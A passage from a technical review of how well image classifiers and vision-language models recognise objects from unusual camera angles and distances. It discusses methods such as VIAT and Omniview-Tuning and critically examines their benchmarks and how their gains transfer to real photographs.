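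For the physical test, Dong and colleagues took 100 phone pictures of each of eight objects, with white paper underneath to simplify the background. They reconstructed each object from its pictures, found the worst camera position for ResNet-50, and filmed the object from around that position. They then scored 100 frames from each video.

| Physical object | Frames that ResNet-50 got wrong |
|---|---|
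| First warplane | 100% |
| School bus | 100% |
| Keyboard | 100% |
| Shoe | 100% |
| French loaf | 99% |
| Pineapple | 95% |
| Second warplane | 81% |
| Orange | 0% |

The orange is probably an exception because it looks much the same from every side. Alcorn and colleagues also found that a classifier was far more accurate on ball-like objects in random poses.

These images from a real camera show that searching a reconstruction can find bad camera positions for a physical object, but they don't give a precise rate of transfer. Frames from one video are nearly identical, so the effective sample size is closer to eight than to 800. Dong and colleagues also don't report a failure rate for the reconstructions of these eight objects or provide matching videos from ordinary positions. A classifier that already struggled with the second warplane on white paper would have failed on many frames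 even without the search.

They repeated the procedure without white paper, using a chair and a keyboard indoors and a street sign and a traffic light outdoors. ResNet-50 misclassified every published photograph taken from the bad positions, but they published only a few for each object and reported no failure rates.

ImageNet-V, a test set from the same project, contains 100 renderings of each of the 100 synthetic objects, with camera positions drawn from the distributions that ViewFool found for ResNet-50. Dong and colleagues tested 40 classifiers on it. Most had 70–80% accuracy on ordinary views of the same objects, but none exceeded 50% on ImageNet-V. Classifiers adversarially trained against small pixel changes also did poorly, since their training had not covered changes in camera position.

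### How VIAT trains a classifier

ViewFool found views that fool classifiers but did not train a classifier on them. *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) added that step in a method called VIAT. VIAT alternates attack and training, as Mądry and colleagues did, but its attack chooses camera positions instead of pixel changes.

Ruan and colleagues first had to make the search faster and more varied. *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023), an extended version of the work, reports that ViewFool's search takes 8 hours per object on one graphics processor. At that rate, a single pass over VIAT's 900 training objects would take 300 days. The new search, GMVFool, takes 3 minutes per object, or 45 hours for all 900, partly because it uses a much faster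 kind of radiance field.

GMVFool also changes the shape of the distribution. ViewFool uses one bell curve, which can cover only one bad region, but a chair may be hard to recognise both from directly above and from behind. GMVFool uses a Gaussian mixture, which is a weighted sum of several bell curves:

$$p(u)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\omega_k\,\mathcal{N}(u\mid\mu_k,\sigma_k^2),\qquad v=a\tanh(u)+b$$

Each of the $K$ curves has a centre $\mu_k$, a spread $\sigma_k$ and a weight $\omega_k$, and the weights add up to 1. The second equation keeps the camera within its limits, because tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. For the angle around the object, $a$ is 180 degrees and $b$ is 0, so $u=1$ gives 137 degrees and $u=3$ gives 179.

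The training objects come from IM3D, a collection of 1,000 synthetic objects that Ruan and colleagues put together. It covers 100 ImageNet categories with ten objects each. Nine objects per category are for training and one is for testing. Training starts from a classifier that already recognises ordinary ImageNet photographs of these categories, and it proceeds as follows:

1. The program builds a radiance field for each object from rendered pictures of it.
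2. It runs GMVFool on every training object for 50 rounds, with 15 bell curves per object.
3. At each later pass through the training data, it picks one object per category at random and updates that object's distribution with ten more rounds. The other distributions stay as they are. Over 60 passes, each object gets six or seven updates.
4. To make a training image of an object, it uses the object's own distribution half the time and that of another object in the same category the other half. It draws a camera position and renders the object from there.
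5. It mixes these renderings with ordinary ImageNet photographs at a ratio of 1 to 32 and adjusts the classifier to reduce its loss on the mixture.

Step 3 saves time but relies on each distribution being wide enough to stay useful while the classifier changes. Step 4 addresses a problem that appeared late in training, when the distributions narrowed and the classifier began to overfit to a few views. Sharing works because objects of the same kind tend to have similar bad camera positions. Ruan and colleagues show this for four sofas, whose maps of loss against camera angle look much alike.

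Only about 3% of the training images are renderings. The rest are photographs, which probably helps the classifier keep its accuracy on ordinary pictures.

### Gains on rendered views

The main test used worst-case views of the objects held out from training. The baselines included two forms of augmentation with renderings, one from the usual camera positions for each category and one from random positions.

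| Training | ResNet-50, worst views | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ViT-B/16, worst views | ViT-B/16, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs only | 8.98% | 85.60% | 29.10% | 92.88% |
| Plus renderings, usual views | 19.30% | 85.76% | 46.48% | 92.78% |
| Plus renderings, random views | 33.52% | 85.82% | 67.34% | 92.78% |
| VIAT with ViewFool's single curve | 58.75% | 85.66% | 82.03% | 92.70% |
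| VIAT with the mixture | 59.61% | 85.70% | 83.13% | 92.56% |

VIAT raised ResNet-50's accuracy on the worst views by 50.6 points. Training on random views alone raised it by 24.5 points, so about half of the gain came from choosing the views adversarially. The mixture added less than a point over the single curve in this test. When the test views came from ViewFool, it added nearly 5 points for ResNet-50.

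Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs hardly changed. Adversarial training against pixel changes usually lowers that accuracy, but learning to recognise a chair from above needn't make it harder to recognise one from the front.

Unlike AlexNet in the earlier experiment, these classifiers improved a great deal on objects they had not seen, likely because they were trained on nine objects per category instead of one. But the networks were also better, and the camera could not move nearly as far from the object, so we can't isolate the effect of more training objects by comparing the two results.

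The 59.61% is somewhat uncertain because Ruan and colleagues don't make clear whether they ran a new search against each trained classifier before testing it. If they reused views that were bad for the ordinary classifier, the test may have missed other positions where the trained one is weak.

### Gains on photographs

Ruan and colleagues also tested ResNet-50 on several existing datasets, keeping only the categories that overlapped with their training set. The table includes the classifier trained with random views, which helps separate the effect of worst-case training from the effect of adding renderings.

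| Test set | Contents | Ordinary | Random views | VIAT | VIAT's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ObjectNet | Household objects at home, with varied rotations, backgrounds and camera angles | 35.92% | 36.02% | 37.39% | 1.47 |
| CO3D | Frames from videos filmed around everyday objects | 64.68% | 64.90% | 66.04% | 1.36 |
| OOWL | Objects photographed from drones | 51.41% | 51.24% | 52.13% | 0.72 |
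| MIRO | Objects photographed in a studio from all over a sphere | 57.41% | 58.78% | 65.86% | 8.45 |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs selected because a classifier got them wrong | 19.03% | 18.65% | 20.32% | 1.29 |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, cartoons, toys and other depictions | 45.06% | 45.09% | 46.51% | 1.45 |
| ImageNet-V | Renderings from bad positions | 28.15% | 32.83% | 38.96% | 10.81 |

A separate test used Objectron, a collection of short videos that people filmed while moving around an object. This test has no random-view baseline.

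| Objectron category | Ordinary | VIAT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe | 76.28% | 76.73% | 0.45 |
| Camera | 81.42% | 86.93% | 5.51 |
| Mug | 97.67% | 99.07% | 1.40 |
| Chair | 38.82% | 39.75% | 0.93 |
| Computer | 60.19% | 63.40% | 3.21 |

The gains of 1.47 points on ObjectNet and 8.45 points on MIRO are 3% and 17% of the 50.6 points gained on rendered worst views. These percentages are not a reliable measure of how much robustness carries over, because they compare a gain on whatever views the photographers chose with a gain on the worst views.

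The ordinary ResNet-50 classified 97.67% of the Objectron mugs correctly, compared with 8.98% of the rendered worst views, so accuracy on the mugs had little room to improve.

Suppose a share $q$ of the photographs in a collection are as hard as the rendered worst views, and VIAT helps as much on those photographs as it did on the renderings but changes nothing on the rest. The overall gain would then be $q$ × 50.6 points. ObjectNet's result would be consistent with complete transfer if 3% of its photographs were that hard, and MIRO's if 17% were. Nobody has measured $q$ for these collections, so the same results could also mean that hard views are common and VIAT helps with few of them.

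The differences between the collections give some support to the first explanation. Ruan and colleagues report that MIRO covers a full sphere of camera positions and that CO3D and OOWL do not. Among the sets of photographs, MIRO had by far the largest gain, and it also gained the most from training on random views. But MIRO's studio pictures of single objects also look more like the training renderings, which could explain its larger gains.

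ObjectNet fits this explanation less well. Its photographers deliberately turned objects to unusual angles, so 3% seems a low estimate for its share of hard views. Its photographs also have varied backgrounds, and the classifier may mislabel an upside-down chair in a cluttered kitchen because of the clutter as well as the angle. If the clutter alone were enough to cause the error, better training on camera angles would not correct it.

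Some of the small gains may have nothing to do with viewpoint. VIAT raised accuracy on ImageNet-R by 1.45 points, almost the same as on ObjectNet, even though ImageNet-R includes cartoons and paintings, where camera position is not the main difficulty. Adding renderings does not by itself explain these gains, because training on random views changed accuracy on both datasets by no more than 0.1 points. Training on worst-case views may make a classifier slightly better at unfamiliar images in general. Ruan and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so it is also unclear how much a difference of 1.4 points would vary between runs.

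ImageNet-V is a more useful comparison. It contains only renderings from bad camera positions, yet VIAT's gain on it was 10.8 points, about a fifth of the gain on the held-out IM3D objects. Much of the drop therefore appeared when the objects and the method of choosing views changed, without any real capture. The gain on MIRO's photographs was only 2.4 points lower than on ImageNet-V, or 78% as large. The two collections show different objects from different positions, so 78% is not a measure of how much of the gain transfers to real capture, but the comparison suggests that 17% is a poor estimate of it.

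### A benchmark that reuses the training objects

VIAT's largest published accuracy gains are on ImageNet-V+, a larger set of renderings from bad camera positions. It contains 100 views of each of 1,000 objects, or 100,000 images in all, according to an appendix by Ruan and colleagues. In the extended version, they confirm that these are the 1,000 objects in IM3D, which also supplied VIAT's training objects. Unless they trained separate classifiers for this test, which they don't mention, 90% of the images show objects that the VIAT classifiers were trained on. This overlap can matter a lot. Alcorn and colleagues found 6.7% error on known objects and 89.2% on new ones.

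The camera positions also favour some classifiers over others, because Ruan and colleagues chose them by using GMVFool to attack an ordinary ViT-B/16, the same kind of network that VIAT later trained. Because the positions stay fixed, the benchmark does not test whether a trained classifier has new weak views.

| Classifier | Ordinary | VIAT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 15.74% | 31.28% | 15.54 |
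| Inception v3 | 11.33% | 35.68% | 24.35 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 12.61% | 26.89% | 14.28 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 14.27% | 33.79% | 19.52 |
| DenseNet-121 | 13.90% | 34.53% | 20.63 |
| ViT-B/16 | 11.80% | 75.49% | 63.69 |
| DeiT-B | 17.46% | 61.09% | 43.63 |
| Swin-B | 24.00% | 79.25% | 55.25 |

VIAT's 75–79% is far above the 29.37% scored by the best of 40 classifiers without it, but for the reasons above, it is a poor estimate of how VIAT would do on new objects. Ruan and colleagues also tested vision-language models, which match images to text, and these lost accuracy on the benchmark too.

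After VIAT, ResNet-50 scored 59.61% on worst views of new objects but only 31.28% on ImageNet-V+, even though most of the objects in ImageNet-V+ had appeared in training, which should have made the test easier. The views chosen to fool ViT-B/16 may have been harder for ResNet-50, or the two tests may have allowed different sets of labels, but Ruan and colleagues do not explain the difference. ResNet-50's simulated gain is 50.6, 15.5 or 10.8 points, depending on which set of renderings is the reference, so the share of the gain that seems to carry over to photographs also depends heavily on that choice.

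The last three classifiers in the table are transformers, which gained 44 to 64 points, compared with 14 to 24 for the convolutional networks. Ruan and colleagues report results on photographs only for ResNet-50, which had one of the smallest gains on ImageNet-V+, so those results may understate how much VIAT could help a transformer.

### A guarantee for nearby camera positions

The extended version adds ViewRS, a method that certifies a classifier for small camera movements. It starts from a usual view of the object, renders 1,000 views from randomly shifted camera positions, and finds the label that the classifier gives most often. If that label leads by a wide enough margin, a mathematical result guarantees that it will remain the most common when the starting position moves by less than a distance called the certified radius. The guarantee has a 0.1% chance of being wrong because it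 relies on random samples.

A radius of 0.1 allows a movement of about 18 degrees around the object, 7 degrees up or down, or 3 degrees of tilt, if only one of these changes. VIAT raised ResNet-50's average radius from 0.105 to 0.150 and its certified accuracy from 41% to 77%. For ViT-B/16, the average radius rose from 0.167 to 0.201 and certified accuracy from 78% to 94%.

The guarantee covers the label predicted most often across many randomly moved cameras, so the classifier can still misclassify individual images. It also applies only to images rendered from the reconstruction. Photographs differ from these renderings in lighting, noise and background, and the guarantee does not bound the effect of those differences. The certified movements are small compared with the full range that VIAT trained on, and they start from ordinary views rather than the worst ones.

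### The missing photographs

None of these experiments compares VIAT's gain on rendered and photographed worst views of the same objects. To do that, researchers would need to find the worst camera positions for a set of physical objects, then photograph each object and render its reconstruction from those positions. They would also need to score an ordinary classifier and a VIAT classifier on both sets of images. Because the objects and viewpoints would be the same in both sets, the difference between the two gains would show how much of VIAT's gain is lost in real capture.

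Both projects came close to showing whether this training carries over to real capture. Dong and colleagues filmed physical objects from bad positions but had no classifier trained to handle them. Ruan and colleagues had the trained classifiers and, for the extended version, filmed real objects and searched for their worst views. They used the videos to show that searching with more bell curves finds a wider variety of bad views, but did not report how often the trained classifier got those views right.

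Ruan and colleagues did publish some examples of real objects in unusual views. The ordinary ResNet-50 labels one mug a teapot and another a pillow, while the VIAT version recognises both as mugs. Selected examples can't give a success rate, since there may be other photographs where both classifiers fail or where only the ordinary one is right.

The same test would need photographs from ordinary positions too, because if the classifier can't recognise an object from the front, its failures at other angles are little evidence about viewpoint. It would also need a new search for bad positions for each trained classifier. Otherwise, a classifier trained with VIAT could score well on the old bad positions while failing at others that nobody had photographed.

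## Fine-tuning vision-language models on many views

A vision-language model such as OpenAI's CLIP contains two networks, one for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet so that each picture's embedding is close to that of its own caption and far from those of other captions. To classify a photograph, a user writes a sentence for each possible label, such as "a photo of a chair", and the software picks the label whose embedding is closest to the photograph's. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the model has no fixed list of labels and the user can add new ones without further training. The software usually measures closeness by cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. The distance is 0 if they point the same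 way and 1 if they are at right angles.

CLIP is robust to changes in style but less so to unusual camera angles, probably because people rarely post photos taken from such angles, such as a chair seen from directly above. In *Omniview-Tuning*, Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned CLIP and similar models to correct this. Their method relies on a large stock of ready-made views, so it doesn't need to search for bad camera positions as VIAT does.

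### How Omniview-Tuning works

The training set, MVCap, has 4.6 million captioned images of about 95,000 objects. About 2.45 million of them (53%) are renders of 24,495 3D models, each shown from 100 random viewpoints in the upper hemisphere. The rest are frames from MVImgNet, a collection of videos of real objects, with about 30 frames per object. Another vision-language model generated the captions. It sometimes mislabeled a couch as a bed when the viewpoint changed, so Ruan and colleagues included the correct category in its prompt.

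Training on these captions teaches the model indirectly that two views show the same thing. Omniview-Tuning adds a second loss that compares the views with each other:

$$\min\Big[L_{\text{match}}+\lambda\max_{|O_i|=K}\sum_i\sum_{j\in O_i} d(z_{ij},c_i)\Big]$$

Here $L_{\text{match}}$ is CLIP's usual loss for matching images to captions, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the new term. The embedding of view $j$ of object $i$ is $z_{ij}$, $c_i$ is an anchor for that object, and $d$ is the cosine distance. The published formula also has a constant margin. The inner maximum picks the set $O_i$ of the $K$ views farthest from the anchor, with $K=5$ in the main experiments. The outer minimum then adjusts the model to bring those views closer to the anchor.

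The anchor is a weighted average of the object's embeddings. A view gets more weight if it lies close to its five nearest neighbours, so one strange view can't move the anchor far.

In a made-up example, a chair has three views whose embeddings lie in a plane and differ only in direction. The embedding of "a photo of a chair" points at 5°. With only three views, each has just two neighbours, and the anchor is at 17°.

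| View | Direction | Weight in the anchor | Distance from the anchor | Pulled in if K = 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front | 0° | 0.35 | 0.05 | No |
| Side | 10° | 0.45 | 0.01 | No |
| Above | 70° | 0.20 | 0.39 | Yes |

Moving all three views to their plain average, at 26°, would bring the view from above from 65° to 21° from the text, but it would also push the front and side views from 5° to 21° away. Moving only the view from above to the anchor leaves it 12° from the text and doesn't disturb the other two. In practice, the other views can shift a little because all of them pass through the same network.

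The choice of outliers mattered less than this example suggests. In a test on a small model, pulling in randomly chosen views gave an average accuracy of 51.5% on four sets of unusual views, and pulling in the outliers gave 52.6%. On ordinary images, the figures were 70.2% and 70.7%. Including the loss at all mattered more. Fine-tuning the largest OpenCLIP model raised its average on the unusual views from 53.4% to 57.5% without the loss and to 62.3% with it.

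To preserve the model's existing abilities, Ruan and colleagues left the text network alone and changed little of the image network. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small correction to them. For a table of 1,000 by 1,000 parameters, LoRA trains two thin tables, 1,000 by 8 and 8 by 1,000, and adds their product to the original. This takes 16,000 new numbers instead of a million. A second small module transforms the finished image embedding, and the model uses a mixture of 10% transformed embedding and 90% untransformed embedding. In the largest OpenCLIP model, training adjusted 11.8 million of 428 million parameters.

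### Accuracy before and after

The table shows accuracy before and after fine-tuning. OpenCLIP and MetaCLIP are later versions of CLIP trained on other data, and BLIP is a related model. B/32, B/16 and L/14 are types of image network, and L/14 is the largest. OOD-CV Pose contains photographs of objects in unusual poses. ImageNet-V+ (the rendered bad views) and MIRO (the studio photographs) were also used to test VIAT.

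| Model | ImageNet (ordinary) | CIFAR-100 (ordinary) | ImageNet-V+ (rendered) | OOD-CV Pose (photographs) | MIRO (photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP B/32 | 66.5 → 67.8 | 75.8 → 65.0 | 37.1 → 59.5 | 46.9 → 52.8 | 33.0 → 35.4 |
| OpenCLIP B/16 | 70.1 → 71.9 | 77.0 → 69.0 | 44.2 → 61.7 | 48.5 → 56.9 | 34.6 → 42.4 |
| OpenCLIP L/14 | 75.2 → 77.3 | 83.7 → 79.2 | 53.2 → 69.8 | 52.4 → 57.3 | 42.3 → 50.0 |
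| MetaCLIP B/32 | 67.6 → 69.7 | 77.7 → 71.8 | 41.0 → 54.8 | 48.9 → 55.1 | 34.8 → 35.6 |
| MetaCLIP B/16 | 72.1 → 73.8 | 78.9 → 73.9 | 49.6 → 64.8 | 48.9 → 55.2 | 38.5 → 39.2 |
| MetaCLIP L/14 | 79.1 → 77.7 | 84.1 → 84.0 | 66.4 → 75.4 | 58.9 → 57.0 | 48.1 → 46.4 |
| BLIP B/16 | 52.9 → 61.7 | 67.0 → 66.6 | 36.8 → 54.8 | 50.8 → 55.2 | 27.0 → 31.5 |
| Average change | +2.3 | −5.0 | +16.1 | +4.9 | +3.2 |

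The average gain on OOD-CV Pose is 30% of the gain on ImageNet-V+. But the ImageNet-V+ gain is probably inflated, because the benchmark's objects come from IM3D, one of the sources of MVCap's 3D models, and Ruan and colleagues do not describe any step to keep the test objects out of training. On ImageNet-V, the older set of rendered bad views, the average gain was only 5.5 points, close to the 4.9 on OOD-CV Pose. As with VIAT, most of the apparent loss between simulation and photographs depends on which renderings are used as the reference.

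The gain on OOD-CV Pose seems specific to pose, because the seven models gained an average of only 0.2 points on other OOD-CV photographs, which the paper groups with changes such as drawing style. MetaCLIP L/14 is the exception to the general improvement. It started with the highest accuracy on both sets of photographs and lost almost 2 points on each, though it gained 9 points on ImageNet-V+.

ImageNet results understate how much accuracy the models lose on ordinary images, because Ruan and colleagues included ImageNet's own training pictures in the fine-tuning. On CIFAR-100, a set of small ordinary pictures not used in the fine-tuning, OpenCLIP B/32 lost 10.8 points. The same model lost 7.8 points on sketches and 10.7 on ImageNet-R's paintings and cartoons. The published average that includes these two sets fell by only about 2.5 points, partly because the model gained 8 points on another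 set. Larger models lost less. *Probing CLIP's Comprehension of 360-Degree Textual and Visual Semantics* (2026) fine-tuned CLIP's image network on panoramas with LoRA and also reports that the model lost more of its original ability as it got better at handling panoramas.

These results don't show whether the real video frames or the renderings produced the gain on photographs, because every version of the training used both. Separating their effects would require training one model only on the renderings and another only on the same number of real frames, then testing both on the same photographs. Until someone does that, the 4.9-point gain can't count as robustness that carried over from simulation, since the real frames alone might account for all of it.

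### When the image network is part of a larger model

Many multimodal chatbots use CLIP to process pictures and a language model to write the answer. Ruan and colleagues put a fine-tuned CLIP into four of these chatbots and counted how often their answers named the correct category.

| System | ImageNet-V+ (rendered) | OOD-CV Pose (photographs) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, 7 billion parameters | 20.4% → 26.4% | 46.4% → 46.5% |
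| LLaVA, 13 billion | 21.2% → 26.4% | 48.6% → 48.2% |
| OpenFlamingo, 3 billion | 24.6% → 30.0% | 37.7% → 38.0% |
| OpenFlamingo, 4 billion | 25.3% → 29.8% | 43.3% → 44.4% |

Fine-tuning raised the systems' scores by about 5 points on renderings but hardly at all on photographs. There may have been little room for improvement on the photographs, because by this strict count both LLaVA models did slightly better on unusual poses than on ordinary OOD-CV photographs. Scores were lower on unusual poses under a looser count that accepts words with a similar meaning. By that count, the smaller LLaVA scored 67.5% on ordinary photographs and 58.7% on unusual poses, and fine-tuning raised its score on unusual poses only to 59.1%.

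### Views that contain too little information

No amount of training would help a model recognize objects from some viewpoints. A painting seen edge-on is a thin line, and nothing in the image distinguishes it from a shelf. In *Not all Views are Created Equal*, Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024) call this an accidental viewpoint, where the camera happens to line up with the object in a way that hides its three-dimensional shape.

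They looked for such views in nine widely used image models, including CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2. They scored each view by the average cosine distance between its embedding and those of views from nearby camera positions. A high score means that a small camera movement changes the embedding a lot. They labelled a view unstable if its score was in the top 3% for that model and dataset.

They then sorted the unstable views into two clusters, a tight one made up mostly of accidental views and another of views that are merely uncommon, such as a cushion seen from an odd side. On average, the sorting agreed with a human annotator's labels for accidental views 78.3% of the time.

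The table shows accuracy on ABO, a set of rendered household products, and on CO3D's real video frames. The last two rows are averages over all nine models, each with one extra layer trained to predict the category.

| Test | Stable views | Uncommon views | Accidental views |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, renderings (correct label in top five) | 68.7% | 42.6% | 3.0% |
| CLIP, real frames (correct label first) | 78.6% | 68.5% | 48.4% |
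| Nine models, renderings | 94.2% | 80.5% | 70.7% |
| Nine models, real frames | 97.4% | 87.8% | 75.0% |

The nine models lost about as much accuracy on accidental views in real frames (22 points) as in renderings (23 points). But the real frames don't isolate the effect of camera angle, because many of the unstable ones showed objects that were blurred, upside down or partly hidden.

The views that different models identified as accidental overlapped moderately, but those they identified as uncommon hardly overlapped at all. For a typical pair of models, only 12% of the views that either identified as uncommon were identified by both. This makes sense if accidental views depend on the object's shape and uncommon ones on each model's training data. Because each model faced a different set of uncommon views, their scores on these views are not a fair way to rank them. For example, SigLIP lost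 less than 1 point on its uncommon real frames, while DINOv2 lost 15 on its own set.

More varied training could help models with uncommon views, but when a painting is photographed edge-on, the model needs another picture. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) found that newer image models, including DINOv3, still do worse as the camera moves away from known views, though it tested them on outlining objects rather than naming them.

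Another approach changes the image instead of the model. In *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception*, Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025) build a rough 3D model from a single image, render it from many sides, and give the classifier the rendering that looks most like a typical photograph. This raised accuracy on the worst rendered views from 12% to 62%.

Singhal and colleagues also tested the method on real CO3D frames. Accuracy rose by 43.8 points on frames where the classifier had given the correct label a probability below 0.3, and by 26.8 points where the probability was below 0.5. These gains are large partly because of how they chose the frames. When the correct label's probability is below 0.3, the classifier is usually wrong, so almost any change to the picture can only help. The selection also leaves out most of the frames that the classifier already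 got right, and a new rendering could make the classifier get some of those wrong.

### Tests of multimodal models

*AdvDreamer Unveils* (Ruan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) includes a physical test that comes closest to the matched comparison VIAT lacks, though it tests models without special training. The researchers photographed 12 household and traffic objects in their usual positions. Software cut the object out of each photograph, estimated its 3D shape, turned and resized it, and blended it back into the background. A search over these changes found the poses that OpenCLIP handled worst. The researchers then put the real objects in those poses and filmed them, which gave 3,807 frames.

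| Test | Usual position | Generated bad pose | Filmed bad pose | Share of the drop that survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, naming the object | 100% | 0% | 51.3% | 49% |
| LLaVA-1.5, multiple choice | 83.3% | 25.0% | 33.6% | 85% |
| LLaVA-1.5, yes or no | 100% | 25.0% | 45.1% | 73% |

OpenCLIP's drop may have shrunk the most because the search used OpenCLIP. Any flaw in a generated image that helped fool OpenCLIP would have made the search more likely to select that image, and filming the real object removes the flaw. The search did not use LLaVA, and more of LLaVA's drop remained in the real footage. Ruan and colleagues attribute the gap to differences between generated and real images and to variation in the camera's position and settings. These shares are rough because the test covered only 12 objects.

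They tested GPT-4o on generated pictures. It correctly answered 75.4% of questions about the original photographs, 56.3% after random changes of pose and 50.3% after the worst changes. Some of the drop in accuracy may come from the software that redrew the pictures, because the originals did not go through it. Their benchmark, MM3DTBench, contains 215 images, some generated and some filmed. Most of the 13 models they tested on it scored below 50%, and Claude 3 scored 30.0%.

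One model did much better in a test that used only renderings. For *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024), Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues rendered 51 objects without backgrounds, upright and rotated, and offered two labels for each of 147 images. On the rotated objects, people with unlimited time chose correctly 98.9% of the time and Gemini 1.5 Flash 97.7%. The best of five image-only networks scored 70.1%, against 50% for guessing. GPT-4 and Claude models also lost accuracy when the objects were rotated. Ollikka and colleagues had picked nearly half of the rotated images because another network failed on them, which made the test harder for networks than random poses would be. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* reported in 2022 that networks trained on very large datasets were fairly robust, so Gemini's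 score is not a complete surprise.

Newer models have replaced all of these, so the older models' scores are a poor guide to how well current systems recognise objects. Several tests from 2026 cover newer models but measure geometry skills instead of object recognition. *Lost in Space?* (2026) tested whether models could work out how a camera had moved between two pictures of a real room. GPT-5 scored 0.66 and 0.64 on two datasets, compared with 0.99 and 0.92 for LoFTR, a program that matches points between images. In *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), GPT-5.4 could nearly always tell whether an object had turned (97.9%), but it averaged 54.4% over eight tasks that included estimating the angle.

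Fine-tuning on synthetic images can also improve this kind of skill. *Ultimate3D* (2026) trained models to describe the camera's position relative to an object, using 240,000 questions and answers about generated images, and reports an average accuracy improvement of 29.7%. A model can misjudge the angle of a mug and still recognise it, so these scores do not measure how often GPT-5 or GPT-5.4 would misname an object photographed from an unusual side.

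## Distance and object size in the frame

VIAT and Omniview-Tuning train models mainly on changes of camera angle. Distance changes an object's size in the image, and almost every classifier already trains on objects of many sizes because ordinary augmentation cuts a random rectangle out of each training photograph and resizes it to a fixed size, often 224 by 224 pixels. This usually makes objects larger in training than in testing.

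Suppose an object fills 30% of the width of a square photograph. If a training crop has half the photograph's side length and contains the whole object, the object fills 60% of the crop's width, or 134 pixels once the crop is resized to 224 by 224. The usual test resizes the whole photograph to 256 by 256 pixels and keeps the central 224 by 224. The object is then 77 pixels wide, or 34% of the crop's width.

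Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019), in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*, worked out the average effect. For square photographs and square crops, the relation is:

size in testing ÷ size in training = σ × 256 ÷ 224

Here σ is the side length of the training crop as a fraction of the photograph's. With standard settings, σ varies from 0.28 to 1, so an object can be less than a third as wide in testing as in training, and is about 80% as wide on average.

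### Fine-tuning the last layers

The simplest correction is to use larger test images. Dividing the training size of 224 pixels by 0.80 gives 280, close to the 288 pixels at which a ResNet-50 trained at 224 did best without further training.

But a larger image also changes the values inside the network. ResNet-50 produces a grid of values for each of 2,048 features and averages each grid into one number before it chooses a label. A 224-pixel image gives a 7 by 7 grid, and a 448-pixel image gives a 14 by 14 grid. Averages over more cells are less likely to be zero or very large. At 64 pixels the grid is only 2 by 2, and the share of averages that are exactly zero rises from 0.5% to 29.8%, so the final layer receives values unlike those it was trained on.

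Touvron and colleagues corrected this by fine-tuning on the same training photographs, resized and cropped as in testing. They adjusted only the final layer and the batch normalisation before the averaging. Batch normalisation rescales values to a standard range. The table gives ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet.

| Test image | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 64 px | 29.4% | 41.7% |
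| 128 px | 65.4% | 67.7% |
| 224 px | 77.0% | 77.1% |
| 288 px | 78.4% | 78.6% |
| 384 px | 77.7% | 79.0% |
| 448 px | 76.6% | 78.4% |

Testing on larger images alone raised accuracy by 1.4 points, and fine-tuning added another 0.6. The fine-tuning took about 18 hours on top of 134 hours of ordinary training. Training at 384 pixels from the start took 349 hours and reached only 78.2%.

To check the cause, Touvron and colleagues trained another ResNet-50 on random crops of a fixed size, which don't enlarge the objects at random. Larger test images raised this network's accuracy by only 0.6 points, from 74.6% to 75.2%. The size mismatch therefore seems to explain more than half of the original 1.4-point gain. The rest may come from the extra detail in a larger image. Random enlargement still helped, since the network trained without it was 2.4 points less accurate at 224 pixels.

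ImageNet's test images are real photographs, so these gains hold for real capture, but mostly for objects that the photographer framed well. A follow-up with the same main title, *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* (Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues, 2020), also tested networks on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs chosen to resemble the original test set. The smallest network, EfficientNet-B0, gained 1.7 points on ImageNet and 2.3 on ImageNet-V2. The much larger B7 gained 0.1 on ImageNet and lost 0.3 on ImageNet-V2. Its test images had grown by only 5%, compared with 43% for B0, so it had less to gain.

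Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2020), in *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that this fine-tuning helped only marginally on ImageNet but often substantially on the harder photographs in ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. They picked the best of eight image sizes for each network using the test photographs themselves, so the reported gains are somewhat larger than a user could expect. On a set of artificially damaged images already cropped to 224 pixels, larger sizes rarely helped, because enlarging such an image adds no detail.

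### What later training recipes do

Many later recipes make the training images smaller instead of the test images larger. PyTorch's *How to Train State-Of-The-Art Models Using TorchVision’s Latest Primitives* (2021) trains ResNet-50 on 176-pixel crops and tests it at 224. Doing so raised accuracy by 0.16 points and made training 10% faster, but deeper networks lost 0.1–0.2 points. By the formula above, the smaller crops raise the average size ratio from 0.80 to about 1.

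PyTorch gained another 0.22 points of accuracy by resizing test photographs to 232 pixels instead of 256 before taking the central 224. This makes objects slightly smaller, so their sizes in training and testing match slightly less well, but the crop covers 93% of a square photograph instead of 77%, which may be why accuracy rose. The network still did better with larger test images after both changes, another sign that detail matters as well as size.

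*ResNet strikes back* (Wightman, Touvron and Jégou, 2021) reports the same effect for two of its three training procedures. The exception was the procedure that already used smaller training images.

Vision transformers usually use the same crop size in training and testing, according to *Input Resolution Downsizing as a Compression Technique for Vision Deep Learning Systems* (2025). *SigLIP 2* (2025), a family of vision-language models, switches to the final image size for the last 5% of training, much as Touvron and colleagues did with their fine-tuning. It also has a version that accepts images of different sizes and nearly preserves their aspect ratio. *UniViTAR* (2025) describes the same approach in several other recent transformers. This can preserve detail, but a distant object still fills only a small part of the frame.

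### Zooming and shrinking in software

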